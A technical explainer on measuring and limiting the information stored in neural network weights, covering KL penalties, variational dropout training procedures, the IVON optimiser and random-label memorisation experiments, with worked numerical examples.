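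The KL divergence does not depend on the choice of parameters, as long as the noise and the prior change with them. Achille and Soatto point out that this holds only if the constant C is included. If we store the square root of a positive weight, the logarithm halves, the noise variance falls from α to α/4 and the score rises by 0.69 nats. But the prior's interval on the logarithmic scale also halves in length, so C falls by 0.69 nats and the total stays the same. In the earlier example, a log-uniform prior on w + 10 is a different prior from a log-uniform one on w, and including C does not determine which to use.

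### Measuring a network trained without noise

The same calculation can measure the information in a network's weights after ordinary training. Achille and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed and find the noise that would minimise the expected loss plus β times the KL divergence to a prior. This noise is hypothetical and does not have to be added to the network in use. They define the information in the weights at level β as the KL divergence at this optimum.

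One can compute the noise from the curvatures, or find it by gradient descent on each α with the centres fixed. A method that needs less computation gives all the weights the same relative noise and increases it until the total loss has risen by a chosen amount Δ. For weak noise this happens at α = 2Δ/Σŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. Setting Δ = βK/2 gives the best shared noise level for that β.

The result is the precision the task requires, which can differ greatly from I(w; D). A weight may need high precision but end up almost the same whatever the dataset. Suppose the variance of ln|ŵ| across training sets is only 0.0001. At α = 0.01, the Gaussian channel formula then gives an upper bound of 0.005 nats of information, although the score is 2.30.

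Curvature also shrinks as predictions become more confident. In logistic regression with one weight and an input of 1, an example contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability given to the correct label. This contribution falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. The weight grows as p rises, but the example's contribution to ŵ²H still falls from 0.43 to 0.05. Training longer on a memorised example can therefore lower the score without the network forgetting anything.

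### The Fisher-information version

Achille and colleagues often replace the Hessian H with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights change. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ. Computing F requires inputs but no correct labels, because F averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. F is close to H when the network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly. F never has negative curvature, unlike H, so it can also be used before training reaches a minimum.

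They use additive Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Their proof again leaves out the factor ½ in the expansion. With it restored, the best noise variance for a single weight is β/(H + β/τ²), and the information is

½[ln(1 + τ²H/β) − 1 + ŵ²/τ² + 1/(1 + τ²H/β)].

With τ = 1 and β = 1, the weight of 0.5 holds 2.62 nats at a curvature of 400 and would hold 0.125 nats at a curvature of zero. If the curvature stays at 400 and the prior widens, the information grows without limit, like ln τ.

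The Fisher version also allows correlated noise. Suppose two weights of 0.5 affect the predictions only through their sum, and each has a curvature of 400. With independent noise, the total information in the weights is 5.25 nats. Correlated noise can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing the predictions, so the total is only 3.09 nats. The log-normal model, whose noise is independent, counts such shared information twice. But the Fisher version loses invariance to rescaling, because both the additive noise and the prior have a fixed scale.

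Achille and colleagues compared their measure with the true mutual information in a toy problem with one parameter. The task was to estimate the mean of 100 measurements. Several parameter values gave the same estimate, but the loss curved more sharply around some than others. The mutual information was about 4 nats, while the measure with the best Gaussian prior was between 4,000 and 5,000. Both quantities fell when the training batches were smaller.

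The size of this gap is hard to explain. With the best Gaussian prior, the average KL divergence per parameter is half the average logarithm of the ratio of the prior's variance to the noise variance, so a value of 4,000 nats would require a typical ratio of e^8000.

They also trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. After 30 epochs (passes over the data), networks trained with smaller batches had a smaller trace of F. Training on fewer of the ten classes also reduced the trace. This is weak evidence about the information in the weights, because the trace depends on their scale. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it, so scaling up those weights would reduce the trace without changing the predictions.

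The proposed explanation for the effect of batch size is that noisier training leaves sharp minima sooner. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, training would behave as if it were minimising L + (T/2) ln det F, where T increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. When each α is optimal, the penalised loss is L + (β/2) Σ ln(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ) plus a constant, which has nearly the same form. Ordinary training may therefore already limit information to some extent. The noise in real stochastic gradient descent differs between directions, and for that case the explanation relies on later extensions of the theory.

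They also show that, under several approximations, I(w; D) depends both on the curvature, measured by F, and on how far the final weights move when the dataset changes. A sharp minimum can therefore hold little information if its position is stable. To illustrate this, they trained a network twice to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, replacing one training example the second time. The final weights moved only a short distance relative to the curvature, which suggests that the network had not memorised that example.

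### Singular learning theory and quantisation

The estimate of ½ ln N nats per weight assumes that the loss rises in every direction. In neural networks it often doesn't, as rescaling shows. Singular learning theory describes such models by the volume of the region in which the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε. For small ε this volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss curves upwards in all K directions, λ = K/2. Directions that leave the loss unchanged make λ smaller. For the two weights that matter only through their sum, λ is ½ instead of 1.

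Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to description length. They construct a code that describes first a model and then the data, and prove that its length exceeds the ideal by λ ln N plus smaller terms. The classical excess is (K/2) ln N, where K is the number of weights, so 2λ replaces K. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true source of the data exactly.

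They tested the connection on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. At successive stages of training, they rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 per token. Over a wide range of training steps, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98. Both quantities rise during training, so a shared trend could account for much of the fit. The theory also predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, increases linearly, rather than the number of values itself.

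Urdshals and colleagues also multiplied every weight by Gaussian noise of the same relative size. The largest noise that kept the loss within the limit mostly fell as λ rose, as expected. The pattern for additive noise was less clear, probably because the weights changed in size during training. This supports using relative rather than additive noise to compare stages of training.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure volume with a proper prior, the distribution of the weights before training. They estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in a region near the trained weights where the predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average. The information is the negative logarithm of this probability. They report that the information rises as language models train,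 and that overfitted networks have smaller volumes and so more information.

For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the probability was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is almost 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a single-precision number and about ten times the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings. The 39-bit figure is probably too high, because the method tends to underestimate the volume. Weights that have moved far from their initial distribution also count as improbable, even if the task doesn't require them to be precise.

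A network whose weights need more precision does not necessarily generalise worse. Fan and colleagues measured the low-loss regions of several networks on the same 60 MNIST images. Networks trained on all 60,000 images had much smaller regions than those trained on the 60 alone, but reached 97.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 67.5 per cent for the others. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. In modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs shrank the region and greatly improved test accuracy, while the training loss hardly changed.

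## Training a network with the penalty

The curvature formula gives the best noise for a network that has already reached a minimum. Training has to find the weights and their noise together, by gradient descent on a random loss. The steps are the same for Gaussian and log-normal noise, but some techniques that make training work are exact only for Gaussian noise.

### The procedure for one layer

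Every weight has two trainable numbers, a centre and a noise level. For Gaussian noise these are θ and ln σ², where σ² = αθ² is the variance of the noisy weight. The pseudocode describes one fully connected layer.

```
START
  theta   = ordinary random weights, or those of a trained network
  log_s2  = -10 for every weight

EACH TRAINING STEP
  mean    = inputs × theta
  var     = inputs² × exp(log_s2)     (square each input separately)
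  totals  = mean + sqrt(var) · z      (new z from N(0, 1) for each total)
  run the rest of the network on the totals
  data    = cross-entropy, averaged over the batch
  alpha   = exp(log_s2) / theta²
  penalty = sum of KL(alpha) over all weights
  loss    = data + (beta / N) · penalty
  change theta and log_s2 by one gradient step

TEST
  totals  = inputs × theta
  (or average the predictions of several noisy copies)
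```

The starting value of −10 comes from *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019), which used it for a translation model. It makes the standard deviation of the noise 0.0067, so a weight of 0.05 starts with α ≈ 0.018. Because θ² can be almost zero, a program should keep α within a finite range when it computes the ratio.

The theoretical data loss is a sum over all N training examples, but each training step uses a batch of M. Kingma and colleagues multiply the batch's summed loss by N/M to estimate the full sum, then add the whole penalty. Dividing both terms by N gives the version in the pseudocode, where the penalty is multiplied by β/N. With 50,000 examples and β = 1, this factor is 0.00002. Dividing the penalty by a batch size of 500 instead of by N would make the effective β 100. If a language model's loss is an average per token, N is the number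 of training tokens, not the number of documents.

For log-normal noise, the program draws z from a standard normal distribution, computes ε = exp(√α z − α/2), and multiplies the weight by ε. For a given z, ε is a smooth function of α, so gradient descent can adjust α. For the truncated version, Neklyudov and colleagues draw a uniform random number and convert it with the inverse of the truncated distribution's cumulative distribution function, which is also smooth.

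At test time one can use the centres as ordinary weights or average the predictions of K noisy copies, which takes K times as long. Neklyudov and colleagues gained almost no accuracy from averaging. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) compared the centres with an average over 64 copies for image classifiers with Gaussian weight noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy only from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent, but it reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.152 to 0.021.

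The choice also affects how much information the network contains when it is used. The penalty limits the information in a single noisy copy, but not in the centres, because they are exact numbers. Estimating each centre from 64 copies would cut the noise variance by a factor of 64 compared with one copy, and could give up to three more bits per weight.

### Drawing noise for totals instead of weights

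The simplest program draws one set of noisy weights per batch. All the examples then share the same noise, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. Let V be the variance of one example's loss and C the covariance between the losses of two examples in the batch. Kingma and colleagues show that the estimate of the total loss has variance

N² [V/M + C(M − 1)/M].

Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. With a batch of 1,000 and a covariance of 1 per cent of V, the second term is ten times the first.

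Drawing separate weights for every example would make C zero with respect to the noise. But a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand units would need a million random numbers per example, and the computer could no longer process the batch as one matrix product.

The local reparameterisation trick has the same effect at much lower cost. The weights influence the loss only through each unit's total, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. The program can therefore draw the total b directly:

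b = γ + √δ ζ, with γ = Σ aᵢθᵢ and δ = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ².

Here aᵢ are the inputs, and ζ is a standard normal variable drawn separately for each example and unit. The layer now needs a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million.

The trick also makes the gradients for the noise levels more accurate. These gradients indicate whether more noise would hurt, and training estimates them from how the loss varies with the random draws. The effect of one draw is hard to isolate when a thousand contribute to the same total, but with the trick a single draw, ζ, supplies all the noise in that total.

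Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients in a network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST with batches of 1,000.

| How the noise is drawn | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One set of weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
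| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

The local reparameterization trick reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 3 to 6 compared with sampling one set of weights per batch. After 100 epochs, the variance was still 12 to 20 times higher than without noise.

An epoch took 7.4 seconds with the local reparameterization trick and 1,635 seconds with separate weights for every example, the slowest method, which is a 220-fold difference. Compared with using one set of weights per batch, the trick lowers gradient variance but offers no speed advantage. The trick needs a second matrix product to compute δ, which helps explain why sparse variational dropout layers take twice as long to run as ordinary ones.

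The trick is exact for a fully connected layer with independent Gaussian noise. In a convolutional layer, the same filter weights act at many positions in the image, so noise in a weight should affect all those positions together. In their formula, Molchanov and colleagues draw separate noise at each position and ignore this correlation. Gale and colleagues note that they ignore it too.

Sampling separate noise at each position can weaken the limit on information. Suppose a later layer averages over 7 × 7 positions with similar inputs. The averaging reduces the variance of separate noise by a factor of 49, but it would not remove noise in a shared weight. The data loss therefore understates the harm that real weight noise would do. The same problem can arise in a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, because it applies the same weights to every token.

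### The approximation for log-normal weights

A sum of log-normal variables is neither log-normal nor Gaussian, so there is no simple exact way to draw the total. One can match its mean and variance with a Gaussian:

γ = Σ aᵢŵᵢ and δ = Σ aᵢ²ŵᵢ²(exp(αᵢ) − 1).

Achille and Soatto use this approximation in their theory and justify it with the central limit theorem for layers with many inputs. It works best when many inputs contribute similar amounts and the noise is weak.

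The approximation fails when the total is strongly skewed, because a Gaussian has zero skewness. With 100 equal contributions, the skewness of the total is 0.03 at α = 0.01, 0.6 at α = 1 and 41 at α = 4. At α = 4, rare huge multipliers dominate the total, so its distribution is very different from a Gaussian with the same variance. The approximation can also make a total of positive terms negative, which log-normal noise cannot do because it never changes a term's sign.

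A program can also sample the weights themselves once per batch, but this makes the gradients noisier. Multiplying a unit's output by noise instead of its weights, as in structured Bayesian pruning, avoids this problem. Each example then needs only one multiplier per unit or filter, which the program can sample exactly.

### Making strong noise trainable

Suppose a program trains θ and α and computes the noisy weight as w = θ(1 + √α z). The gradient for θ is then the gradient for w multiplied by

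∂w/∂θ = 1 + √α z.

At α = 20 this factor has a standard deviation of 4.5 and is negative 41 per cent of the time, so it often reverses the direction of the step.

Molchanov and colleagues instead train θ and σ and write the same weight as w = θ + σz, so ∂w/∂θ is 1. The weight's distribution and the loss stay the same, and only the coordinates for gradient descent change. They call this the additive noise reparameterisation and combine it with the local reparameterisation trick.

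The change of coordinates also changes the effect of the penalty. With σ held fixed, shrinking θ raises α and so lowers the penalty. When the noise is strong, the penalty is close to θ²/(2σ²), so it acts on θ like weight decay with coefficient 1/σ².

In a test on a network with two layers of 1,000 units, the additive version converged much faster than the original, reached a better value of the objective and removed more weights. The original also produced a sparse network once Molchanov and colleagues removed the cap on α, so the additive version helps a lot but is not necessary for sparsity.

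For log-normal weights, ∂w/∂ŵ is the multiplier ε, whose variance is 1.7 at α = 1 and 54 at α = 4. If the totals are approximated as Gaussian, one can train ŵ and the variance v = ŵ²(exp(α) − 1) separately and recover α = ln(1 + v/ŵ²). This removes the random factor, but the approximation is poor when the noise is strong, which is when the variance of ε is a problem.

### Choosing the noise levels

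A separate α for each weight lets training remove individual weights, but it doubles the number of trainable values. Weights that share an α have the same noise level, though each still has its own random draw. Sharing also makes the gradient for α steadier, because that gradient combines contributions from many weights. Achille and Soatto found that using one α per convolutional filter helped stabilise training.

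Sharing also has a drawback, since the weights in a group rarely need equal precision. For example, if two weights have ŵ²H of 100 and 4, where H is the curvature, and β = 1, their best separate α values are 0.01 and 0.25, and their scores add up to 3.00 nats. If they share one α, its best value is 0.019 and the scores add up to 3.95 nats. The noise raises the data loss by the same amount in both cases. Using one α per layer is simpler still, but then training can remove a weight only by removing the whole layer.

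A cap on α, such as the limit of 1 that Kingma and colleagues set, prevents the noisiest gradients. It also keeps α too low to identify useless weights, so it suits regularisation but not pruning. Gaussian noise no longer needs a cap when training uses θ and σ. Log-normal noise with the unbounded prior still needs one, because without it the best solution is infinite noise.

### Introducing the penalty gradually

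The penalty can remove weights too early, as it did when Molchanov and colleagues trained large networks from random weights. One of the two remedies they describe is warm-up, which sets β to 0 for the first epochs and then raises it linearly to 1. The final objective stays the same, but the network has time to fit the data first. Gale and colleagues also tried a cubic increase on the translation model and saw no significant gain over a linear one.

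The other remedy is to start from a network that has already had ordinary training. Molchanov and colleagues needed only 10 to 30 more epochs when they did this, at a learning rate of 0.00001. When they started from random weights, they trained for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0001 to zero.

Starting from a pretrained network is risky if the aim is to prevent memorisation, because the network may already have memorised its data. Molchanov and colleagues found that a network pretrained on random labels could keep fitting them under the penalty, even though an empty network had a lower total loss. Warm-up poses a milder form of this risk if β stays near zero for long.

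Molchanov and colleagues choose between starting strategies by comparing the final value of the total loss. The choice had little effect on the small LeNet networks but a large effect on VGG. However, a lower total loss does not guarantee fewer errors. When Neklyudov and colleagues penalised each layer of their VGG-like network in proportion to the computation it required, the network reached a better value of the original, unscaled objective, but its error rose from 7.5 to 9.0 per cent.

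Other regularisers can obscure the effect of β. In their experiments with random labels, Achille and Soatto used no weight decay and chose large batches of 500 to reduce the randomness of gradient descent. They also had to adjust the learning rate to the dataset, because the network could overfit small training sets only at a higher rate.

### How training goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What helps |
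|---|---|---|
| Early collapse | The network gives every input the same prediction, and the loss stays near ln 10 for ten balanced classes | Warm-up or a pretrained start |
| Underfitting | The training loss levels off far above that of the same network without noise | A smaller β or less initial noise |
| Exploding gradient variance | The loss jumps between batches or overflows as the largest α rise | Training θ and σ, or a cap on α |
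| Wrong factor of N | The final noise levels change with the batch size alone | Dividing the penalty by N when the loss is a mean |
| Batch normalisation cancels the noise | α rises while the data loss hardly changes | Separate noise for each weight or example |
| Growing weights cancel the noise | Weights keep growing while the noise does less and less harm | Multiplicative noise, or a limit on weight size |

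A constant prediction can be a failure of training, but with random labels it can also be the true optimum. To tell which it is, one can restart training from a pretrained network and check whether the total loss ends up lower.

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each unit's total and divides by the standard deviation. If all the weights of a filter share one random multiplier for the whole batch, the multiplier cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Training can then raise α and lower the penalty without losing any precision.

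Separate draws do not cancel in this way, but they distort the statistics that batch normalisation saves for test time. If the noiseless total has a variance of 1 and the noise adds 0.5, the saved standard deviation is about 1.22. A network that uses the centres at test time produces values about 18 per cent too small. Recomputing the statistics with the centres corrects this. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) instead freezes the saved statistics during training with weight noise, which proved more stable.

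Growing weights are mainly a problem for noise of a fixed absolute size, which has less effect as a weight grows. In layers followed by batch normalisation, the weights can grow without changing the predictions. Multiplicative noise grows with the weight, so this growth doesn't weaken its effect. However, larger weights in the last layer still make predictions more confident, which allows more noise without any forgetting.

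### The large pruning comparison of 2019

Gale and colleagues were the first to apply sparse variational dropout to models as large as a Transformer for English–German translation and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran more than 4,000 experiments and compared sparse variational dropout with magnitude pruning and with a method that penalises the number of non-zero weights.

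On the Transformer, variational dropout did slightly better than magnitude pruning at low to moderate sparsity, but worse once 80 per cent or more of the weights were removed. It also took 1.65 times as long to train. On ResNet-50, it matched or outperformed magnitude pruning at most sparsity levels. It kept accuracy above 70 per cent with less than 4 per cent of the weights, compared with 76.7 per cent for the unpruned network.

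Part of this advantage came from how variational dropout distributed the remaining weights among the layers. It kept a larger fraction of the weights in the first and last layers, whereas magnitude pruning removed the same fraction from every layer. When Gale and colleagues left the first layer unpruned, pruned the last layer less and trained for 50% longer, magnitude pruning outperformed variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels.

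Variational dropout also more than doubled the memory needed for ResNet-50. Training with it took 9.75 hours on 32 accelerators, compared with 12.5 hours on 8 for magnitude pruning, so it used about three times as many accelerator-hours.

The starting noise was critical for ResNet-50. With ln σ² at −10, the network could not match the accuracy of the original. At −20 it was accurate, but training removed no weights. Only −15 gave good results. For a weight of 0.01, the starting α is 0.45 at −10, 0.00002 at −20 and 0.003 at −15.

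The best pruning threshold also varied. On LeNet-300-100, lowering it from ln α = 3 to 0.1 increased the share of weights removed from 97.5 to 99.1 per cent and reduced accuracy from 98.4 to 98.1 per cent. On ResNet-50, the threshold hardly mattered. The comparison measured pruning and did not test whether either method reduces memorisation.

### Noisy weights in larger networks

Shen and colleagues give several reasons why variational training fell behind as networks grew. It doubles the number of trainable values, the sampled noise makes gradients less reliable, and plain gradient descent on the centres and standard deviations works poorly under both conditions. Their optimizer, IVON, instead calculates the size of the noise from an estimate of the curvature.

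At each step, IVON draws noisy weights w = m + σz around the centres m and computes the gradient g of the mean loss. It then multiplies g by (w − m)/σ². If the loss has curvature h, moving a weight by w − m changes its gradient by h(w − m), so this product averages to h. IVON keeps a running average of h and sets

σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)),

where δ is the strength of weight decay and λ is usually the number of examples N. This is the optimal additive noise from the previous section, with β = N/λ, updated throughout training.

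Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The model with 773 million weights reached a validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. The model with 125 million weights reached 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with AdamW. Training took almost the same time with both optimizers. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.5 per cent accuracy when they averaged 64 noisy copies, compared with 75.2 per cent for AdamW and 76.6 per cent for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

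These results show that networks of this size can train well with noisy weights, but they don't show that a tight limit on information is harmless. With so much text, the limit at β = 1 is very loose. Even if each of 125 million weights added 5 nats to the penalty, the total would be only 0.0125 nats per token, compared with a loss of 2.88 nats per token at a perplexity of 17.9. IVON also differs from variational dropout in using additive Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, whereas variational dropout uses multiplicative noise and a log-uniform prior. The log-normal optimizer of Nishida and colleagues uses noise closer to that of variational dropout, but the largest language model they trained with it was the 124-million-weight GPT-2.

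Later work supports the claim that IVON adds little overhead. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports that IVON lengthened training by 0.8 per cent for the ViLT model and 4.2 per cent for the larger BEiT-3, which also needed moderately more memory. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports about 1 per cent more computation, but warns that some settings need care. IVON needs less computation than sparse variational dropout, partly because it draws one set of weights per batch and avoids the second matrix product. When several processors share a batch, each can draw its own noise, which reduces the variance of the gradient.

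Better gradients have not made training with the penalty faster than competing methods. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) added a correction that lowered the perplexity of a 125-million-weight GPT-2, but tripling the batch size gave similar results with the same amount of computation.

Training can also be unstable. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts in a network with only 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Shen and colleagues themselves warn that too small a starting value for the curvature creates too much initial noise, which can destabilise training. They recommend starting values between 0.01 and 1 and, for Transformers, limits on the size of each update.

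Much of the work on language models in 2025 and 2026 applies weight noise only during fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) puts noise on only r numbers per layer, where r is the rank of the added matrices, so each layer has just 2r variational parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) starts from the same loss, expected cross-entropy plus a KL penalty, and aims to make language models less overconfident.

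The noise can also be useful in itself. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) used 64 noisy copies of a model to sample 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. This improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent, but only when the most uncertain parameters were removed first, probably because giving them random values can damage the model. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses λ to control the noise during reinforcement learning, since a smaller λ makes a model's answers more varied.

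In all these fine-tuning methods, the penalty applies only to the added parameters. It can limit what the model stores from the fine-tuning data, but it does not affect what the frozen weights already store from pretraining.

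## Testing whether the limit prevents memorisation

An information penalty is meant to stop a network from memorising its training data. The cleanest test is to train the network on images with randomly assigned labels. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the network can beat chance on the training images only by storing labels in its weights. Its accuracy on new images must stay at chance, which is 10 per cent for ten classes.

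Zhang and colleagues made this test well known in 2017 by showing that ordinary convolutional networks fit random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, even with standard dropout. A training accuracy slightly above 10 per cent does not necessarily mean the network has memorised labels, because the most common class among 30,000 random labels usually makes up about 10.3 per cent of them. A network can predict that class every time while storing almost nothing.

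### Why memorising should stop at β = 1

Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, per image. Predicting a random label correctly and with certainty removes this loss, but the weights must then hold 2.30 nats about the label, which adds at least 2.30β nats to the penalty. Memorising the label can therefore lower the sum of the loss and the penalty only if β is below 1.

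Partial memorisation follows the same rule. If the weights hold m nats about N random labels, the average cross-entropy cannot be lower than N ln 10 − m. The penalty is at least βm, so

total loss ≥ N ln 10 − (1 − β)m.

The right side is linear in m, so it is lowest when the network stores every label if β < 1, and when it stores none if β > 1. Achille and Soatto therefore expected a sudden transition between the two, at the same β for every dataset size and architecture.

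The 30,000 labels contain 69,078 nats of information, or 99,658 bits (about 12.5 kilobytes). A network that guesses uniformly and incurs no penalty has a total loss of 69,078 nats. A network that stored the labels perfectly with the smallest possible penalty would have a total loss of 34,539 nats at β = 0.5 and 138,155 nats at β = 2.

Real networks probably need more than the minimum. With x for the images and y for the labels, the information in the weights splits into two parts:

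I(w; D) = I(w; x) + I(w; y|x).

Only the second part helps to predict random labels, but the penalty covers both. The computable penalty is also larger than I(w; D) on average, because the prior never matches the weights exactly. If storing a label adds c nats to the penalty, the transition moves from β = 1 to β = 2.30/c. So β = 1 is the highest value at which memorising could reduce the total loss, and the actual transition should be somewhat lower. The argument also assumes that an empty network has no penalty, which requires a prior that such a network can match.

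### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Achille and Soatto trained a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on the central 28 × 28 pixels of CIFAR-10 images. The network had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 1.39 million weights. They varied β and the number of training images. For each combination, they trained for 360 epochs at two learning rates and kept the better network.

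With random labels, for various dataset sizes, training accuracy was high at small β and fell abruptly near β = 1. The published map of accuracies interpolates between the trained networks, so it shows only roughly where the transition occurs.

A second experiment used 10,000 randomly labelled images and values of β from 0.01 to 100, and added an all-convolutional network and a ResNet. All three architectures went from complete memorisation to underfitting before β reached 1. The ResNet's transition was sharp and happened close to β = 1.

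Thirty thousand labels take up only 0.07 bits per weight in the small AlexNet, and the network memorised them when β was low, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it stopped memorising at higher β.

The third experiment measured how much the score −½ Σ ln α rises when a network has to memorise. It used 30,000 images with β at 0.1, replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, and trained each network until it converged. Making all the labels random raised the score by about 3 nats per image, compared with the 2.30 nats that a label contains. The unknown constant C cancels in this difference because the network is the same.

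For the whole dataset the rise is about 90,000 nats, which is what lowering every α by only 12 per cent would produce.

The figure of 3 nats per label supports the argument, but it is the difference in information between two trained networks, whereas the transition depends on the difference between a memorising network and one that stores no information. The second difference is larger if the network trained on true labels also holds information. A difference of 3 nats per label would put the transition at β = 0.77, and a larger one would put it lower. The difference may also change between β = 0.1 and the transition, because a larger β penalises information more heavily.

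### Real labels and the test-error curve

Real labels share patterns, so one piece of information can improve the predictions for many images. Suppose a pattern takes K nats to store and saves g nats on each of N images. Storing it is worthwhile if Ng is greater than βK, that is, if β is below Ng/K. With K = 20,000 and g = 2, β must be below 1 for 10,000 images and below 3 for 30,000.

The experiments were consistent with this. Achille and Soatto found a wide range of β above 1 in which the small AlexNet fitted real labels without overfitting much. Test accuracy rose with the number of images and was higher near β = 1. They state that this range requires βN to exceed a constant. But a larger β penalises information more heavily, so the condition should depend on the ratio N/β instead.

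They also compared two ways of changing a network's complexity, using the all-convolutional network on real CIFAR-10 labels. First they changed the number of filters, with weight decay and no information penalty. Test error levelled off as the network grew, whereas the usual account of overfitting predicts that it would rise. Then they kept the size fixed and varied β. Test error followed the classic U-shaped curve, with underfitting at high β and overfitting at low β.

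The experiment supports the claim that β works as a regulariser, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that information in the weights tracks overfitting better than the number of weights does. Most regularisers produce a U-shaped curve of test error as their strength goes from too weak to too strong. A better test would have varied the strength of weight decay in the same network and checked which measure of complexity predicted test error better.

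### Networks that delete everything

Molchanov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10, both with random labels. Sparse variational dropout, at β = 1, removed every weight. The same networks fitted the random labels when trained with binary dropout at a rate of one half on the fully connected layers.

The network pretrained on random labels still fitted them when trained with the penalty, but its total loss was higher than an empty network's, so deleting all the weights was better than at least one way of memorising. This fits the threshold argument at β = 1, where even perfectly efficient storage would lower the loss on the labels by only as much as it raised the penalty. Molchanov and colleagues suggest that their method may penalise memorisation implicitly, but say that the question needs more thorough investigation.

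Neklyudov and colleagues got the same result with log-normal noise on the outputs of neurons. When trained on random labels, their method removed every neuron from a LeNet-5 for MNIST and from a VGG-like network for CIFAR-10, while networks with binary dropout overfitted. They regard this as further evidence that Bayesian regularisation is more powerful than the usual kinds.

A rough calculation suggests a different explanation. LeNet-5 has 1,370 noise variables in their method. With their truncated prior, the penalty for 1 per cent noise is 6.2 nats per variable, or about 8,500 nats in total, and the ordinary weights have no penalty. Guessing uniformly on MNIST's 60,000 labels gives a loss of 138,155 nats, so keeping all the neurons would give a lower total loss than guessing once the network had memorised about 3,700 labels. A network that can overfit under binary dropout should be able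 to memorise that many with 1 per cent noise.

The empty LeNet-5 was therefore almost certainly not the best solution to its training objective. Training removed the neurons before they became useful, much as the penalty on weights can do with real labels. The network failed to memorise because of this early removal, not because the penalty limited the information in its weights.

### Limited information or failed optimisation

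The same doubt applies to the transition near β = 1. With log-normal noise and an unbounded prior, the best solution at every positive β is infinite noise. But the small AlexNet memorised its labels at β = 0.1, so if it was trained with this objective, training must have stopped at a local minimum. Whether the network memorises then depends on whether such a minimum exists and whether training reaches it.

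We can work this out for the single regression weight considered earlier with Gaussian noise. If G is again the number of nats that the noiseless weight saves, the total loss with log-normal noise and the best centre for each α is, up to a constant,

G(1 − e^−α) − (β/2) ln α.

The slope of the loss is zero where αe^−α = β/(2G). The left side has a maximum of 1/e, at α = 1, so if G is below 1.36β the equation has no solution and the noise grows without limit. If G is larger, the loss has a local minimum at some α below 1 and a local maximum at some α above 1. For example, at β = 1, the noise on a weight that saves 5 nats (G = 5) settles at α = 0.11 if it starts below α = 3.6. If it starts above that, it grows without limit and the weight is lost.

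β = 1 has no special role in this calculation. The outcome depends on how much each weight saves, how strong the noise is at the start, and how fast the savings and the noise change during training. At a random start the weights have memorised nothing, so their savings are small, while the penalty already pushes the noise up. Memorising also takes time. In the small Transformers of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, fitting random labels took about 15 epochs when the labels filled 2 per cent of the model's capacity, and about 3,600 epochs when they filled half of it.

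The type of noise matters too. Achille and Soatto used Gaussian noise in some experiments, but they do not say whether these included the random-label runs. If they did, a network that stores nothing has a finite total loss, and the threshold argument makes more sense. Also, because the weights in each filter share one α, training must keep or lose a filter's precision as a whole.

In the range above β = 1, the same network fitted real labels but not random ones. This is the best evidence against a mere failure of training, because it shows that the penalty did not stop the network from learning altogether. The control is not conclusive, however, because real labels produce consistent gradients from the first epochs, which lets useful weights develop before the noise grows large.

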